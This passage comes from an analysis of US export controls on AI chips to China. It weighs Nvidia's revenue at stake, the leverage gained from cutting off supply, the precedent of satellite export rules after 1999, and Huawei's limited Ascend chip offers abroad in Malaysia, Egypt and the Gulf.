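Future sales could be larger. Huang has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, and winning half of it would add about 5% to Nvidia's revenue at the late-2026 rate. The gain would be smaller if Nvidia could have used the same factory capacity for other customers.

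More revenue is at stake when Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Technopolis News cites critics who trace as much as 20% of Nvidia's revenue to demand linked to China. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on foreign data centres could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue in the following year, or 10% to 14% of the late-2026 rate. The premise that Chinese demand funds Nvidia's research is therefore much stronger as an objection to that rule than as a case for selling H200s in China. But Colette Kress expected orders for newer chips to make up the loss, in which case the rule would barely affect Nvidia's research budget.

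### Whether a threat survives its use

Washington tested its power to cut supply in April 2025, when it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. That July, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that allowing H20 sales again was part of negotiations with Beijing over rare earths, the metals that China supplies for magnets and had restricted that spring. This is the best evidence that Nvidia's chips have given Washington leverage. But China was using its own restrictions as leverage in the same talks, so Washington may mainly have regained supplies it had lost.

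The threat looked weaker once Beijing itself began keeping Nvidia's chips out. Sacks said in December 2025 that China seemed to be rejecting American chips because it wanted semiconductor independence.

Buyers also had reason to change their plans. Suppose a company would spend $20 million a year to keep its software running on Ascend as well as Nvidia, and would lose $100 million if its supply of Nvidia chips were suddenly cut off. Supporting Ascend is worth the expense if the company puts the chance of a cut-off above 20% a year. A company that put the chance at 5% before April 2025 should have raised its estimate afterwards.

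A threat to cut off supply can still work after it has been carried out if the other side believes that good behaviour will prevent the next cut-off. When Washington issued the H20 order, it told Nvidia that the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers, but it set no condition that an ordinary buyer such as Tencent could meet to keep its supply.

This creates a conflict within the argument for sales. Washington has to persuade Chinese companies that the supply is safe so that they keep buying, but it only has leverage if Beijing believes the supply could be cut off. Selling for several years and then stopping without warning might avoid this conflict once, but China would keep the computing power from those years, and the threat of a cutoff loses value as Huawei's output grows. Under Epoch AI's optimistic projection for Chinese memory, the threat would have little value left by 2030.

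Supporters of denial also rely on China's dependence on American chips, though they say so less often. Cutting supply hurts Chinese laboratories most while they still need Nvidia chips for training. Supporters of denial would use that leverage now, while supporters of sales would keep it for later.

### American satellites after 1999

People who think export controls destroy markets often cite commercial satellites. In the 1990s American companies launched some of their satellites on Chinese rockets. After a failed launch in 1996, engineers from American manufacturers helped investigate, and Congress concluded that they had passed on knowledge useful for missiles. From March 1999 the State Department licensed satellite exports like weapons exports. A manufacturer needed approval for many parts and for detailed technical discussions with a foreign customer, even one in an allied country.

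American companies' share of the market then fell. A widely quoted count from the online journal The Space Review put their average share of commercial satellite manufacturing at 83% before 1999 and 50% afterwards. The Satellite Industry Association put their share of revenue above 60% in the late 1990s and around 40% in the mid-2000s.

There is direct evidence that the controls contributed. The French company Alcatel designed a type of satellite without any of the American parts covered by the rules, and China launched the first one in 2005. Alcatel and its successor advertised this freedom from American licensing, so customers presumably cared about it.

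But a lot else happened around 1999. American manufacturers had just built dozens of satellites for the Iridium and Globalstar phone networks. Those satellites raised the manufacturers' market share in the late 1990s, but both networks then went bankrupt. Demand slumped after the telecoms bubble burst. European manufacturers merged into larger companies, and Boeing lost customers because its new 702 model had faulty solar panels. Space Systems/Loral, an American company, was winning a large share of commercial orders again by around 2010, although Washington didn't relax the rules until 2014.

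The industry's estimate of its losses is also smaller than the fall in the American market share would suggest. In a 2007 government survey, space companies blamed export rules for about $2.4 billion of lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. Manufacturers worldwide earned roughly $10 billion a year from satellites then. The losses therefore came to about 6% of the market, while the American share fell by 20 percentage points or more. The $2.4 billion may leave out contracts that companies didn't know they had missed, but it also includes products other than satellites. The controls probably explain some of the decline, perhaps a quarter or a third, but nobody has separated the causes well enough to be precise.

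AI chips differ from satellites in ways that mostly strengthen the case for denial. European companies already had the knowledge and factories to build comparable satellites, and Washington could restrict them only by withholding parts. Huawei lacks memory and advanced manufacturing, partly because Washington restricts access to those too. The satellite rules also drove away customers in friendly countries, while the AI chip controls were aimed mainly at China.

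However, lost chip customers may be harder to win back than lost satellite customers. Satellite buyers could return to an American supplier for their next order, whereas developers who learn CANN may stay with Huawei. The rule of November 2026 also covers friendly countries in South-East Asia, which makes the chip controls look more like the satellite ones. If the satellite case is a warning, it applies better to those countries than to China. The National reported that Nvidia had halted shipments to South-East Asia by 26 November.

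### Ascend offers outside China

Sacks was worried about other countries from the start. In 2025 he wanted to spread American AI hardware around the world, with safeguards, before Huawei could catch up (Taipei Times, 2025). When Malaysia appeared to have chosen Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models that May, he announced that "the full Chinese stack is here."

Malaysia's deputy communications minister said the country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later without explanation, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. Developing Telecoms reports that the project's first cloud ran on eight Ascend chips at the time, and that the 3,000 units were a plan by Skyvast, a cloud company, and its Chinese partner Leadyo. Huawei's denial could still be true if Skyvast got the eight chips through another company.

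| Place | Date | Ascend chips | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Skyvast's cloud | May 2025 | 8 in use, 3,000 planned | The ministry withdrew its announcement |
| The Gulf and South-East Asia | 2025 | A couple of thousand offered | No completed sale |
| Latin America | June 2026 | No quantity given | Huawei was considering it |
| Egypt | August 2026 | 2,008 offered | Egypt announced a data centre using Nvidia technology |
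| Malaysia, state AI project | September 2026 | Undecided | Nothing signed |

*Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei's offers in the Gulf and South-East Asia were for its second-best model because the company was making too few 910Cs. The evidence for Latin America is a statement by the head of Huawei's cloud business there, reported in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026).

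The Egyptian bid is the most detailed. Huawei offered to supply 1,408 of its 950-series chips for training and 600 chips for inference within 12 months. The inference chips would be either the same model or the older 910B. The whole offer amounts to at most about 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.1% of Huawei's expected output for 2026. The State Department still thought it worth assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

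Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data centre built on Nvidia technology soon after Xi Jinping visited Cairo in September, according to *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026). The $1 billion probably doesn't cover all the chips, because 200 megawatts could run 100,000 B300s at about two kilowatts each, and those would cost $4 billion at Epoch AI's assumed price. This project too is only a plan, according to *Egito pretende construir centro de dados de IA de US$ 1 bilhão* (Estado de Minas, 2026).

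The gap is widest in the Gulf. Lee's count includes dozens of agreements between Chinese technology companies and Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates since 2018, many of them for surveillance and smart cities. The largest with a published value is a $206 million joint venture with SenseTime, a facial-recognition company. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. In full, the two purchases would provide as much computing power as about 160,000 H100s. Huawei would need about 315,000 of its 950DT chips to match that, nearly all that Epoch AI expected it to make in 2026.

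Malaysia's state project may yet become Huawei's first large export of AI chips. The government was leaning towards Huawei for a programme worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that it was looking at the 910C because the 950 line was still in limited production. If half the budget went on 910Cs at the Chinese price of 110,000 yuan, Malaysia would get about 16,000 of them, or about 4% of the 910Cs that Huawei was expected to make that year.

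### Washington's warning against using Ascend

Foreign buyers of Ascend chips also take a legal risk, because using the chips could break American law, as the Commerce Department warned companies on 13 May 2025. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) says the chips were probably designed or made in violation of US export controls. General Prohibition 10 forbids people to use or otherwise deal in goods when they know that such a violation has taken place. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists the 910B, 910C and 910D as models that Washington presumes to be covered.

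The department first said that the risk applied "anywhere in the world", then removed the phrase during a dispute with Beijing. Lim reports that China's commerce ministry meanwhile threatened legal consequences for anyone who helped carry out the American measures. A data-centre company in Kuala Lumpur could therefore get into trouble with Washington for using Ascends and with Beijing for refusing them.

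It is hard to say how much the warning has deterred buyers, because Huawei had no confirmed export sales of any size even before the warning, and it had few chips to offer. Malaysia would be a good test, because its government would be openly choosing a chip that Washington had named.

### Why Huawei needs a surplus at home first

During a shortage, each Ascend chip that Huawei exports is one that a Chinese customer doesn't get. Customers in China were still waiting for chips in 2026, so Huawei lost nothing by selling there instead of abroad. Beijing would also have to accept Huawei supplying Egypt while Chinese AI developers didn't have enough chips.

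Even if Huawei pushed hard to export, its foreign sales would be small compared with Nvidia's output. If it exported a tenth of its 2026 production, foreign buyers would get about 88,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce. Those chips would still matter to countries that can't get American ones.

Huawei can find foreign customers without shipping chips abroad by renting out chips it keeps in China, as it began to do with its 950DT cluster in November. Those chips also come out of the same limited supply.

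Supporters of sales can point to Huawei's history in telecoms. Huawei entered many countries with cheap equipment, and the China Development Bank lent its customers billions of dollars to buy it. By the time Washington asked its allies to remove the equipment, it was widely installed in their networks. A few small Ascend clusters could lead to similar dependence, since local engineers would learn Huawei's CANN software and the next order would be easier. But Huawei had plenty of telecoms equipment to sell, and its supply of Ascend chips is more limited.

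Subsidised exports would mainly show that Huawei or Beijing wanted a foothold, and they would be cheap to arrange. Huawei indicated a price of 250,000 yuan for a 950DT in China. At that price, the 2,008 chips in the Egyptian bid are worth about $72 million, or 0.6% of Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026. Huawei could give them away for the publicity while customers in China were still waiting for their chips.

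Outsiders could learn more from a second order, especially if the customer paid the Chinese price with its own money and had an Nvidia offer to compare. It would also help to know whether waiting times in China were falling as exports grew. If they were, Huawei would have chips to spare, and Nvidia would be much more likely than in 2026 to lose a market such as Malaysia to it.
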